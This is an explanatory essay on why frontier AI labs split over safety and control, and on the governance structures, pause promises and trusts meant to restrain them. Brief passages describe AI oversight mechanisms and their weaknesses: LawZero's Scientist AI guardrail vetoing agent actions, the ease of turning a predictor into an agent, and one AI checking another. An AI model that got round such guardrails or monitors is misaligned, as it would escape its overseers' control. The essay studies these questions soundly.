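The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, went further. He disputes the claim that careful people must build the same kind of AI as everyone else. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal with about $30 million from donors. Most leading labs are building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that only explains and predicts. Developers could use it as a guardrail:

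1. An agent proposes an action.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm.
3. If the probability is above a set limit, the agent doesn't get to act.

LawZero can help under this plan without leading the race, since other labs could attach the guardrail to their own agents. But Bengio has acknowledged that the guardrail would have to be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks. Building it would therefore involve much of the cost of working at the frontier, which $30 million won't cover. It is also easy to turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. And the labs in the greatest hurry will be the least willing to install a device that stops their products from working.

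Conjecture had already tried to run a company while staying behind the frontier. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started it in London in 2022 to work on alignment. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and gave away large language models. Conjecture took venture capital, with Gross and Andrej Karpathy among its early backers, and planned to sell products to pay for its research. Its policy was to keep findings secret by default if they might speed up AI. In 2023 it turned to building systems that would reason in small steps people could follow, instead of one large model that nobody understands. Conjecture did much less than the larger labs to speed up the race, but it also had much less influence on them. Leahy has since put much of his effort into campaigning for governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. This seems consistent with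 still believing in the danger but no longer accepting the premise that superintelligence is inevitable.

Some newer groups share the founders' fear without concluding that they must build the most capable AI. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes a nonprofit started by Rishub Jain and other former Google researchers. AI companies increasingly use one AI to check another because it is fast, and the nonprofit wants to keep people at the centre of that work. One decent argument for this is that two similar models may share the same blind spots. But studies suggest that AI is already better than people at finding weaknesses in models, and if the gap widens, people will contribute less. RESI, a nonprofit institute led partly by cryptographers, wants to design guarantees of safety in advance. Both groups aim to improve how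 others build AI, so neither has to assume that it must be at the frontier itself.

### The labs compared

Most of the founders feared whoever was ahead when they started, or the way the leaders were competing. Their promises of restraint differ more than their fears do. OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI made the most specific promises, and all three have since played them down, loosened them or questioned them. A vague promise is easier to keep, mainly because nobody can show that the lab has broken it.

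| Lab | Feared actor | Remedy | Need for frontier models | Source of money | Promised restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind (2010) | Careless builders of AGI in general | One careful team with a long lead | Yes, well ahead of everyone | Investors, then Google | Pause near AGI to study the system |
| OpenAI (2015) | Google and DeepMind | A nonprofit that shares its work | Yes | Donors, then investors and sales | Stop competing and assist a careful rival that is close to AGI |
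| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI's leaders | Safety research and an example for rivals | Yes, at or near the frontier | Investors and sales | Go beyond set capability levels only if it meets safety standards |
| Conjecture (2022) | Labs enlarging systems that nobody understands | Alignment research, then AI that reasons in steps people can follow | No | Investors and sales | Keep findings secret if they might speed up AI |
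| xAI (2023) | OpenAI and Google | AI that seeks the truth | Yes | Musk, other investors and sales; now part of SpaceX | Nothing specific |
| SSI (2024) | Labs under commercial pressure | One project with no products along the way | Yes, by the end | Investors only | Release nothing before safe superintelligence; Sutskever now favours gradual release |
| Microsoft's superintelligence team (2025) | Builders of unlimited, autonomous AI | Capable AI for particular problems, under human control | Yes, in chosen fields | Microsoft | Stop work on any system that might run out of control |
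| LawZero (2025) | Every lab building agents | AI without goals, as a guardrail | Eventually, to match the agents it checks | Donors | Build no agents |

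## How disputes over safety and control become new companies

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and SSI all grew out of quarrels among people who knew one another and mostly agreed that AI was dangerous. The quarrels tend to go through the same stages:

1. A small group of people share a fear of advanced AI.
2. They disagree about who should make the decisions.
3. They stop trusting one another.
4. Some of them leave together.
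5. People with the same fear give them money.
6. They need far more computing power than that money will buy.
7. They sell a product that competes with the lab they left.

A shared fear can divide a group because it makes losing an argument more serious. People who think a technology could end the world can't easily leave it to anyone they don't trust. But none of the four splits went neatly through every stage, and the participants disagree about what each split was about.

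### The SpaceX meeting, 2015

When Google bought DeepMind, Larry Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at Musk's company SpaceX. R&D World lists Page, Hassabis, Eric Schmidt of Google and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present, and reports that Musk concluded the council was "basically bullshit". Four months after the meeting, Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI.

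Hassabis was furious. According to a passage from Mallaby's history quoted in *Book review*, Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans in August 2015 "and then used what they had heard to double-cross him". But Musk had already replied "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for a rival lab on 24 June, so the August meeting can't have given him the idea. That hardly clears Musk, who sat on DeepMind's safety council while helping to plan a competitor, and Hassabis's anger suggests that nobody had told him. R&D World's timeline, however, seems to put the meeting before May 2015. If so, Musk's disappointment with the council may have contributed to OpenAI's founding.

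Musk and Page argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, whose account Fortune (2023) summarises. Musk then urged Hassabis not to sell to Google, saying, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." In a later interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Musk said Google had employed probably two-thirds of all AI researchers under a man who "did not care about safety". Mallaby's less flattering explanation is that, after Musk's own bid for DeepMind failed, he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't.

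Both explanations could be true. If Musk reports Page's views accurately, they were a good safety reason to keep Page away from AGI, though not a reason to distrust Hassabis. But neither Musk nor Hassabis describes a precaution that Musk asked for and DeepMind refused. The dispute was mainly about power and partly about strategy, since Hassabis wanted one project and Musk wanted a counterweight. No group left DeepMind to start OpenAI. Musk was an investor and adviser, and OpenAI had to hire its researchers from elsewhere, including Sutskever from Google. Musk says hiring Sutskever ended his friendship with Page.

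### The fight for control of OpenAI, 2017–2018

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers. On 11 August, their AI beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent the following six weeks negotiating over who would own and run the company.

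Musk wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive. In emails that OpenAI published, he proposed a board with four seats for his investment round and three for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes. However, all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new member, so Musk's four directors could have blocked the growth that was supposed to dilute his control.

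According to notes by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, Brockman and Sutskever's one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September the two men told Musk by email that his terms did not meet this condition, and described OpenAI's goal as avoiding an "AGI dictatorship". They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had assured them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual.

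Musk answered nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and refused to keep funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He said that otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI, and he left the board in February when the others refused.

The participants have since given several explanations for his exit:

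- OpenAI's public explanation at the time was a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work, which Fortune (2018) described as expanding.
- OpenAI now says that Musk walked away because he didn't get majority ownership and full control.
- Musk told the jury in 2026 that his co-founders wanted to "get rich". Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reports his testimony that his control would have been temporary, and that the talks about a for-profit were only "brainstorming".
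- Altman testified that Musk left out of jealousy while working on a competing AI venture, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

The documents support parts of each side's case. Musk had someone register a for-profit company in September 2017, which went beyond brainstorming. In Musk's favor, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* quotes Brockman's private journal, in which he wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all" and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The explanation about Tesla was probably true but left out most of what happened.

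The fight was about power, and the published emails contain no argument over how to test a model or when to release one. Brockman and Sutskever treated control as a safety question because they feared what one person might do with AGI. But in the same email they said they did not fully trust Altman either, and he ended up running the company.

Musk left OpenAI by himself and told the staff he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. He started xAI only in March 2023, five years later and four months after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success was probably a bigger reason for starting xAI than the old quarrel, though the quarrel helps explain why he didn't return to OpenAI.

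### Amodei's group leaves OpenAI, 2020–2021

The fullest account of Anthropic's origins is a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* republished. It draws on interviews with current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI and people close to the companies' leaders.

In 2016 Dario Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy concerned about AI and later sat on OpenAI's board. Their friend Brockman visited regularly. One day Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman later saw that conversation as an early sign of how OpenAI and Anthropic would differ.

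Their most serious disagreement about safety came in late 2017. An adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and help governments reach an international agreement. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman proposed selling to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance of power. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason and considered quitting.

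Anthropic's published case for leaving OpenAI lacks a specific objection like this one. But OpenAI dropped the idea, and Amodei stayed for another three years.

Much of the conflict in those years was over trust, rank and credit. After Musk's exit, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei kept Brockman off the project that produced OpenAI's language models. He found out that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama only when Brockman asked him to check a slide, which made him angry.

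Later Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him this. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. If this account is accurate, the Amodeis had good reason to distrust him, whatever they thought about AI risk.

In late 2020, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Altman could have met both conditions without changing any of the company's safety practices. But the demand to report to the board may have been about safety as well as rank, because it would have let Amodei raise safety objections without going through a chief executive he didn't trust.

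In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever discussed notes he had written about Amodei wanting to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted he didn't know precisely what they were. Sutskever wasn't a neutral witness, because he was one of the people Amodei had refused to work under.

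Amodei has attributed his departure from OpenAI to a difference of vision and approach, according to NDTV. In a long memo from his last weeks there, he distinguished companies that try to improve the world by selling products from those that work on AGI's dangers and opportunities for the public good. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds plenty of support for the safety explanation in the *Journal*'s account, which also describes personal slights and power struggles. That seems right, since this split had the strongest disagreement about safety and strategy of the four. The disagreement helps explain why the group built a different kind of lab instead of taking other jobs, and the personal quarrels explain much of the timing.

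### The crisis of 2023 and the departures of 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The process that led to his dismissal began when Sutskever confided his own concerns to her.

Sutskever then wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board wasn't obviously friendly with Altman. The memo's examples included Altman's handling, three years earlier, of the conflict between Amodei and Brockman that led to Anthropic.

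Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. Sutskever's memo was also weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with the other people involved. One charge did concern safety. It accused Altman of lying about a colleague's opinion on whether a model needed an internal safety review. Sutskever later admitted he hadn't known whether the model went through the review. He said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

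The dismissal was therefore mostly about honesty and power, though a board responsible for safety has good reason to worry about a chief executive who misleads it. Over that weekend the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, the lab the Amodeis had left. Sutskever was very unhappy about this. By his account the other directors were more supportive, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

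Sutskever soon backed Altman's return. He said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Fortune (2024) found that the company never delivered it. Five people familiar with the team's work said it had more trouble getting computing power after the board crisis.

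Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities until they reached "a breaking point". But Sutskever wrote in his farewell, which Fortune (2024) quoted beside Leike's, that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ...". In his deposition, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company.

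Sutskever had reasons to be polite. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Press reports that he left over safety may well be right. But if a safety-motivated departure is one where the person gives distrust of the lab's handling of AI risk as a reason, Leike's clearly qualifies, while Sutskever, the one of the two who founded a lab, gave no such reason.

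The rest of the safety staff didn't leave as one group either. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and none of them was among SSI's three founders. The team collapsed over safety and strategy, because its members wanted OpenAI to use more of its computing power for controlling AI and less for products. Founding SSI was a more personal decision by Sutskever, who had a research idea and a reputation that investors would back.

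### Money, computers and a product

| Split | Mainly about | New lab | First backers | Source of computing power | Competing product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX meeting, 2015 | Power, then strategy | OpenAI | Musk, Hoffman and other donors | Microsoft | ChatGPT |
| Control of OpenAI, 2017–2018 | Power | xAI, five years later | Musk | Money from Musk and other investors | Grok |
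| Amodei's group, 2020–2021 | Safety, strategy and power | Anthropic | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Money from later investors and customers | Claude |
| Board crisis and departures, 2023–2024 | Honesty and power, then safety | SSI | Venture capital firms | Google's chips, then Nvidia's | None so far |

Donors who fear AI can get a lab started, but they have not been able to keep one at the frontier. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, while Microsoft later invested $13 billion. In September 2016, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote Microsoft's services. Musk said the terms made him feel "nauseous", and OpenAI got that condition removed. Staying independent of Microsoft became much harder once OpenAI needed billions. SSI raised money from venture capital firms from the start instead of relying on such donors.

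A new lab can also save effort by copying the old one. Musk had left OpenAI saying it would fail, but at the trial he said xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own models on their outputs.

### How often is safety the reason?

Only a minority of the people who leave a major lab to start an AI company do so because they think the lab is dangerous. Keenable's *Two founder factories* covers 15 independent AI labs founded between 2019 and 2025 and follows 43 career paths from five parent groups: OpenAI, Google's AI teams, DeepMind, Meta and Stability AI. The list is selective and doesn't record motives, so any estimate of the share who left over safety depends on what the founders have said.

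Anthropic is the only clear case, or about 7% of the 15 labs. A generous count could add xAI and SSI, making three of 15, or 20%. Counting founders instead of labs raises the 7% to about 19%, or eight of 43 paths, because Anthropic had so many founders. The eight is Keenable's count of those who came from OpenAI, one more than the usual seven. These figures are rough, since some founders may have had worries they didn't mention, and others may have mentioned safety because it helped them recruit.

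The 2023 crisis shows how the same events can lead to companies with different purposes. Murati, who supplied most of the evidence against Altman, later founded Thinking Machines Lab with Barret Zoph, another OpenAI researcher, but she didn't present it as a safer replacement for OpenAI.

The largest departures of 2026 also had other motives. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They want to automate research by having AI propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the process thousands of times. GeekWire attributes Dean's decision to an "itch" to join a start-up, like the one that took him to Google in 1999. The split was friendly enough for Google to invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In the same reshuffle, Hassabis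 gave up running DeepMind to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic is one too, so the legal form is weak evidence that a founder left over safety.

Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had left in January to found Ineffable Intelligence. gentic.news describes his company as a technical bet that reinforcement learning, rather than language models trained on human data, will lead to superintelligence. Former Anthropic researchers started Mirendil the same year to build AI for scientific research. They haven't publicly said they did so because they distrusted Anthropic's safety work.

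Splits over safety are rare, but they have shaped frontier AI more than their number suggests. Anthropic is only one of the 15 labs Keenable counts, yet it now has the strongest public model.

No group is publicly known to have left Anthropic over safety and founded a frontier rival. Anthropic doesn't appear among Keenable's parent labs, and Mirendil doesn't fit the description. One possible reason is that Anthropic's staff trust its leaders more than the Amodeis trusted Altman. Another is that starting a frontier lab has become much more expensive, and few groups of researchers worried about safety could raise the money. Anthropic announced $124 million in funding when it launched in 2021, whereas Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first round, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

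People who leave Anthropic because they think it is racing also have less reason to start another lab, since they would have to join the race. So the lack of a breakaway isn't strong evidence that Anthropic is safe. It is also early to judge how staff will respond to the company's most disputed change. Only in February 2026 did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause even if other labs didn't, and staff can take years to leave. Amodei stayed at OpenAI for three years after he first thought of quitting.

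## The structures meant to hold each lab to its purpose

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, three years and two days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) used the near-anniversary to ask who "actually gets to say no" when a company's mission conflicts with its investors' interests. The question applies to every binding structure the labs have tried. A founder's promise to stay careful is worth more if somebody else can enforce it, but that person has to hear about a decision in time, have the power to block it, and keep the job afterwards.

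### DeepMind: bargaining with an owner

Google accepted two main conditions when it bought DeepMind in 2014. It would keep the lab's technology out of military and surveillance work, and it would set up a board to oversee the safety and ethics of its AI. Hodson's investigation reported a stronger, confidential agreement that gave such a board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

This was a major concession on paper, since Google was promising to give up control of what might become its most valuable asset. But the safety board is known to have met only once, at SpaceX in 2015, when one of its members was already helping to plan a rival lab.

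The condition of sale on military use lasted longer. In 2018 Google publicly promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the decision, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may have changed his mind. But if he hadn't, he would have had to enforce the condition against his own employer, with the threat of resignation as his main leverage.

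Hassabis and Suleyman had seen this weakness early. From 2015 they tried to negotiate partial independence for DeepMind under Google's new parent company, Alphabet. They proposed a board of nine, with three DeepMind insiders, three members from Alphabet and three independents. A majority would take five votes, so neither side could win without at least two of the independents. Control of the board would therefore have depended heavily on who chose them.

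The founders also drew up a plan, as a threat, to leave Google with $5 billion of outside money. Reid Hoffman, who had already backed OpenAI, pledged $1 billion of it. The threat was more serious than it may now sound, because at the rate DeepMind was losing money in 2017, $5 billion would have lasted more than ten years, though the cost of frontier research was about to rise steeply. But Google owned DeepMind's code and computers, so the founders could have taken only the colleagues who chose to follow them.

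By 2018 DeepMind and Google had a term sheet, an outline of a deal not yet written into a contract. It provided $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The deal then collapsed, and serious bargaining was over by 2019, although DeepMind didn't tell its staff that the talks had ended until 2021. DeepMind's founders had argued that no single company should control AI this powerful, and had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in.

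Hassabis and Suleyman both later judged the talks futile. Each of DeepMind's successes had raised the value of what they were asking Google to give up. They had much more leverage in January 2014, when Facebook was bidding against Google and no sale had been signed, but the promises they got then were too loose to last. Founders who want an independent board probably have to get it before anyone knows what the lab is worth, when they also most need the buyer's money.

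### OpenAI: a board with every legal power

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive and choose its own successors, and no investor could remove a director. The board kept control when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

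The cap applied only if the company was enormously successful. An investor whose stake had grown fivefold still wanted it to grow tenfold, as at any other start-up, and so did employees with shares. The structure addressed who would own the wealth from AGI much better than it addressed the pressure to build it.

The board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nobody disputed their right to do this, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no vote.

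Microsoft had computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and it offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to come. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal at risk. The directors could keep Altman out only if they were prepared to lose almost everyone else. Four days after firing him, they agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

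In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. The crisis suggests he was right, at least while the staff have somewhere else to go. Resignations could still threaten OpenAI's board even though the company's lawyers had protected it against investors' votes.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees no specific examples of dishonesty, so the staff had to choose between a popular boss and an accusation they couldn't check. A better-prepared board might have lasted longer, but it is hard to say whether it would have won.

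The crisis is therefore strong evidence about who held power at OpenAI but weaker evidence about safety. The law firm that reviewed the episode found a breakdown in trust, and according to OpenAI's summary of the review, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The board never tried to block a dangerous model, and it might not have known when to try. Helen Toner has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The veto over dangerous releases that the founders planned in 2015 would have done little if someone else decided which releases the board heard about.

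### The conversion of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and spend the proceeds on charity. The company's leaders and investors wanted this, and some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a new structure.

In this case the structure worked, at least in part. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and can go to court to protect their assets. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

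OpenAI completed the conversion that October. It abolished the profit caps and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's share, but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

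On paper, these safety powers are stronger than the old board's because they specify which decision can be blocked. But at the conversion, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. If the company wanted to release a model and the foundation wanted to stop it, much the same people would be deciding for both. The terms could also loosen. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI may go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

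### What the verdict left undecided

Musk's lawsuit could have established whether OpenAI's founding promises bound anyone. But it failed in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

Most legal claims expire a set number of years after the claimant knew, or should have known, about the wrong. Musk sued too late, so Altman and Brockman won the case without a ruling on whether OpenAI had made him an enforceable promise or broken it.

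The outcome matters for other labs because companies usually change in stages. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took billions from Microsoft over the following years and abolished the profit caps in 2025. A donor who waits until the damage is plain may be too late to sue, but one who sues at the first stage has little damage to show. In 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit still controlled everything. The attorneys general were in a better position because they could act on the 2024 proposal before OpenAI carried it out.

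### Anthropic: a trust to choose the directors

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside, and they built their own in layers. The bottom layer is Anthropic's legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose and must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. Willison (2026) found that in 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that it later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. Both versions commit Anthropic to developing advanced AI, so a director who wanted to stop could not justify that by citing the purpose alone.

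The form allows a company's leaders to be careful but does little to make them so. Delaware law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, and its courts will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made its duty somewhat easier to enforce. People harmed by the technology can't sue under this law unless they own enough stock. A company can also drop the status, as Musk's xAI had done by May 2024, while he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission.

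Anthropic itself considered the form inadequate because the law allowed directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". In 2023 it therefore announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a special class of shares lets the trust elect directors, with its number of seats growing in stages to a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

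The trust can influence a decision in this order:

1. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.
2. The trustees can advise the company and speak to the directors they chose.
3. Those directors, if they hold a majority, can outvote the rest of the board.
4. If the directors won't act, the trust can replace them.

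loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, infers the purpose of the advance notice from the company's certificate of incorporation. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that were still undisclosed days before the prospectus came out. But the trustees do not run anything. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy.

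The trustees' power to make appointments is a slow way to stop a training run. It works best against gradual drift from the mission, which they can notice and correct over several appointments. It would be much less useful if the company's leaders decided to train a dangerous model and the trustees found out days later.

The trust was also slow to get its majority, which it gained only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director. In May one of the other three, Jay Kreps, resigned. In early October loops found his seat still empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so for more than four months he could have decided any vote on which the trust's directors and the others split evenly. The trust could have filled the seat,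 and if it meant to restrain a company racing towards superintelligence, it would surely have treated the vacancy as urgent.

Shareholders may also have been able to overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued from the early public descriptions that shareholders could change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Fortune reports that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. loops found no such provision in the certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

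One can argue for an override because trustees can be wrong, and investors are unlikely to put in billions if four or five strangers can destroy the company with no appeal. According to a paper that Fortune describes, Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's but has not resolved the tension between mission and money. OpenAI's investors had no formal override in 2023 and still won, after four days of chaos. An override with a high threshold might make such a fight more orderly. But outsiders cannot judge a safeguard without knowing how large a majority can switch it off.

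### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a more direct restraint. It was a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangers to the precautions the lab must take. It defined a series of safety levels, loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached a new level, Anthropic had to put the matching protections in place before going further, or pause if it couldn't.

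The policy improved Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without delaying it much, if at all. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with stricter filters and better protection against theft. These cost money and blocked some harmless questions. But earlier that month, the company had narrowed the security standard for models at that risk level because part of it proved hard to meet. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

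In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other labs did. It gave several reasons:

- If careful developers stop while others go on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do frontier safety research.
- Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections without help from governments.
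- Governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped when it wrote the policy.

In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports. It also kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic now has the strongest public model, so the first condition is arguably met, and its leaders decide whether the second is.

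The reasons are good, particularly the uncertainty of the tests, but competition is harder to accept as a reason for the change. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause unilaterally makes a difference only when rivals don't pause. If competition is enough to cancel the promise, it was never much of a constraint in the situation it was made for.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on what might make Anthropic stop, calls the policy "the mast it untied". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the plan worked because the sailors refused to untie him. Anthropic could release itself from its policy, because its board could amend it after consulting the trust, and in February the directors chosen by the trust were not yet a majority.

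### What the listing changed

Public investors took on most of the risk of ownership when the company listed, but they got very little power. The company now has five classes of shares. Public investors bought Class A, which carries one vote per share. Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N, which has the same financial rights but normally no votes. Employees get Class E, which carries votes only on a few protected matters. The trust elects most of the board through its single Class T share.

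The important addition is Class F, a single share held by a company the seven founders own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however much stock Anthropic sells. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public's votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

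The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders in effect choose the other three. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* names Dario and Daniela Amodei as two of those three. This arrangement protects Anthropic from the danger people most associate with a stock market listing, that shareholders will replace careful managers with greedy ones. Seven founders who have to agree are also safer than one founder with all the votes, and each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

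The arrangement protects much less against the founders themselves becoming careless. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and staff beat the board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, a similar alliance at Anthropic could overrule the trust by voting. Employees might side with the trust if their leaders did something reckless, since many joined because they cared about safety. But their votes would also affect the value of their own shares.

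Mowshowitz also calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body", and its membership fits that description. In October its trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The trustees have impressive judgement and experience, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they will depend heavily on the company's researchers to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

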